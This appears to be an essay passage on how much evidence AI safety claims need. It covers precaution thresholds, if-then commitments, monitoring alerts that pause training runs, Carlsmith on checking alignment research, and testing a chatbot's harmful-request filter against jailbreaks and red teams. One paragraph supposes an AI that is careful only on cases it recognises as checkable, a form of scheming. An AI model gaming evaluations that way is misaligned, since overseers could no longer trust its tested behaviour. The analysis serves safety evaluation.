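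For some dangers, nobody knows how to argue that a system is safe. Anthropic, sketching safety cases for more capable models, wrote that it was "not yet obvious" how to rule out certain threats from systems with sophisticated strategic abilities. A rule that required such an argument would, for now, ban those systems. Supporters could reasonably reply that nobody should build a system that might cause a catastrophe and can't be shown to be safe, but they should call the rule a ban.

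Other critics worry about demanding too much evidence of danger. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that waiting for strong evidence of harm can delay action until it is too late. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that acts only on proof gives them a reason not to look for it. Casper and colleagues favour starting with rules that uncover evidence. According to thezvi, a September 2026 paper by people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and similarly urges the government to find out quickly what is happening.

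These two positions are compatible because one is about evidence of safety and the other about evidence of danger. A government could require developers to disclose worrying results now and prove safety later, once systems are more capable. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a way to connect the two, in which a company commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model gains a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

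People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree to the commitment, though they may later disagree about whether the model has the capability. The laboratory trial with novices could easily have missed a doubling in their odds of success, so a company that waited for a clear result from such a trial might wait too long.

### Stakes and reversibility

Acting on a danger should often require much less evidence than relying on a remedy, because being wrong has different consequences in each case. This holds even if the same rules of evidence apply to both.

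Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm that costs L. If the probability of the harm is p, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If a harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of the precaution against it, a 1% probability of the harm is enough to justify the precaution. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to reach 1%.

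Now suppose a company will gain B by releasing the chatbot if the filter works, and society will lose L if it doesn't. If q is the probability that the filter works, release is worthwhile when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × L, which means

q > L / (B + L)

If the loss is 999 times the gain, q must exceed 99.9%. A reader who starts at 20% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4,000 to reach that threshold.

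Reversibility lowers the standard of evidence because it limits the loss. If the company can spot a failure and repair the filter after only a hundredth of the harm has occurred, the loss falls to about ten times the gain. The required probability drops to 91% and the likelihood ratio to about 40. A company that publishes its model's weights can't limit the loss this way, because anyone with a copy can remove the filter.

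These formulas also limit the case for precaution. A low standard of evidence suits measures that impose little burden and are easy to undo, such as closer monitoring or a short pause. A permanent ban has a much larger C, and one artificial demonstration of a danger shouldn't be enough to justify it.

If an alert suggests that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, OpenAI staff have 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. If they can't tell, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security. An unexplained alert of this kind is therefore enough to stop a run, whereas OpenAI wanted positive evidence of alignment before it started its largest one. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

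### When neither experiment nor proof can check the argument

A high bar is useful only if someone can tell whether the evidence meets it. In an essay on automating alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people judge them. People judge "number-go-up" work by whether a score improved. They judge normal science, in which he includes mathematics, by whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. They can't judge conceptual research mainly by experiments or formal methods, so they have to think the question through. He thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

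Some alignment research is conceptual, and so are the most important steps in many safety cases. An experiment can show that a model behaved honestly in 10,000 tests, and a proof can show that the model can't open a certain file. But it is partly a conceptual question whether honesty in those tests is a good reason to trust a much more capable successor, and a developer can't answer it by running the same tests again.

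Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. AI systems could do a great deal of the research that people can check, including research on better ways of checking. People could judge the process that produces the research as well as the result. If a system's work has proved reliable wherever they can test it, they have some reason to trust it elsewhere. But a system that recognises the checkable cases might be careful only with those. Carlsmith accepts that *scheming* would call for higher standards of evaluation, and doubts that AI help can always make up for a lack of expertise. For example, he thinks it would be hard to help average online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

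For now, a developer who relies on a conceptual step should state it openly and ask people who disagree to attack it, for example in a dissent report. If the critics find no fault, that is weaker evidence than a successful experiment, because nobody knows how often such critics catch mistakes. A developer could test this by giving them old arguments with known flaws, although those may be easier to spot than flaws nobody has found yet.

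### The least evidence for each claim about the filter

Each of the four claims about the filter needs different evidence. The table gives the minimum a careful reader would need to accept each one provisionally. Higher stakes would call for more evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Tempting evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: the filter can stop a harmful request | One checked record of a block, for a request that the same chatbot answers without the filter | A blocked request that the chatbot would have refused anyway |
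| Mechanism: it responds to what a request is for | Correct predictions, made beforehand, on requests that separate purpose from wording and other likely causes | A plausible explanation and ten blocked jailbreaks |
| Average: it reduces harmful answers across a stated population | A controlled comparison on a large enough sample, with checked grading and a count of harmless requests refused | A high score on a public benchmark |
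| Worst case: no harmful request gets through | None available for the full claim; a proof or a red-team result supports a narrower one | A long public contest that nobody won |

One case is enough for the *possibility claim*, as for any existence claim. The record should show that the filter gave the request a score above the cut-off, and a person should check that the chatbot's unfiltered answer was harmful.

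Testing the *mechanism claim* requires cases where rival explanations predict different results. Suppose the developer's account predicts that the filter will block 95% of harmful requests without telltale words, while word-matching predicts 5%. One blocked request of this kind favours the developer's account by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The developer also needs to test harmless requests that contain the words, because a filter that blocks everything would pass the first test.

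The filter might instead respond to a request's length or formality, and the developer may not have thought of either, so someone else should propose some of the rival explanations. Surprises count against the claim even when they look like successes. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without disaster. Feynman treated the erosion as a warning because the design had not predicted it. Similarly, if the filter stops an attack that the developer expected to get through, the developer doesn't fully understand why the filter works.

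The amount of evidence needed for the *average claim* depends on how rare harmful answers are. Suppose the company randomly assigns conversations to the chatbot with or without the filter, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the filter halves the rate of harmful answers.

| Harmful answers without the filter | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 430 |
| 2% | About 2,300 |
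| 0.1% | About 47,000 |

Ordinary users rarely ask for weapons, so a claim about ordinary use may need the last row of the table. The developer could save a lot of work by testing a collection of harmful requests, but his claim would then cover only that collection. Either way, he has to report how many harmless requests the filter refused and which version of the chatbot he tested. When the chatbot changes, he has to repeat at least part of the comparison.

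Neither tests nor proofs can now justify the *worst-case claim* as the developer stated it, so he should replace it with one he can support. Using the erase-and-check proof, he could claim that if the filter flags a request, it will also flag that request with up to 20 tokens added to the end, provided the running system matches the one in the proof.

With a red-team result, he could say that attackers with a stated level of skill found no universal jailbreak in a stated number of hours. If he needs more assurance than that, he needs a safety case that covers what happens after someone breaks the filter. That case would need evidence that the company notices a successful attack and fixes the weakness before the attack can do serious harm. The company can test its detection by having someone plant a working jailbreak without warning the staff who monitor the chatbot, and timing how long they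 take to find it.
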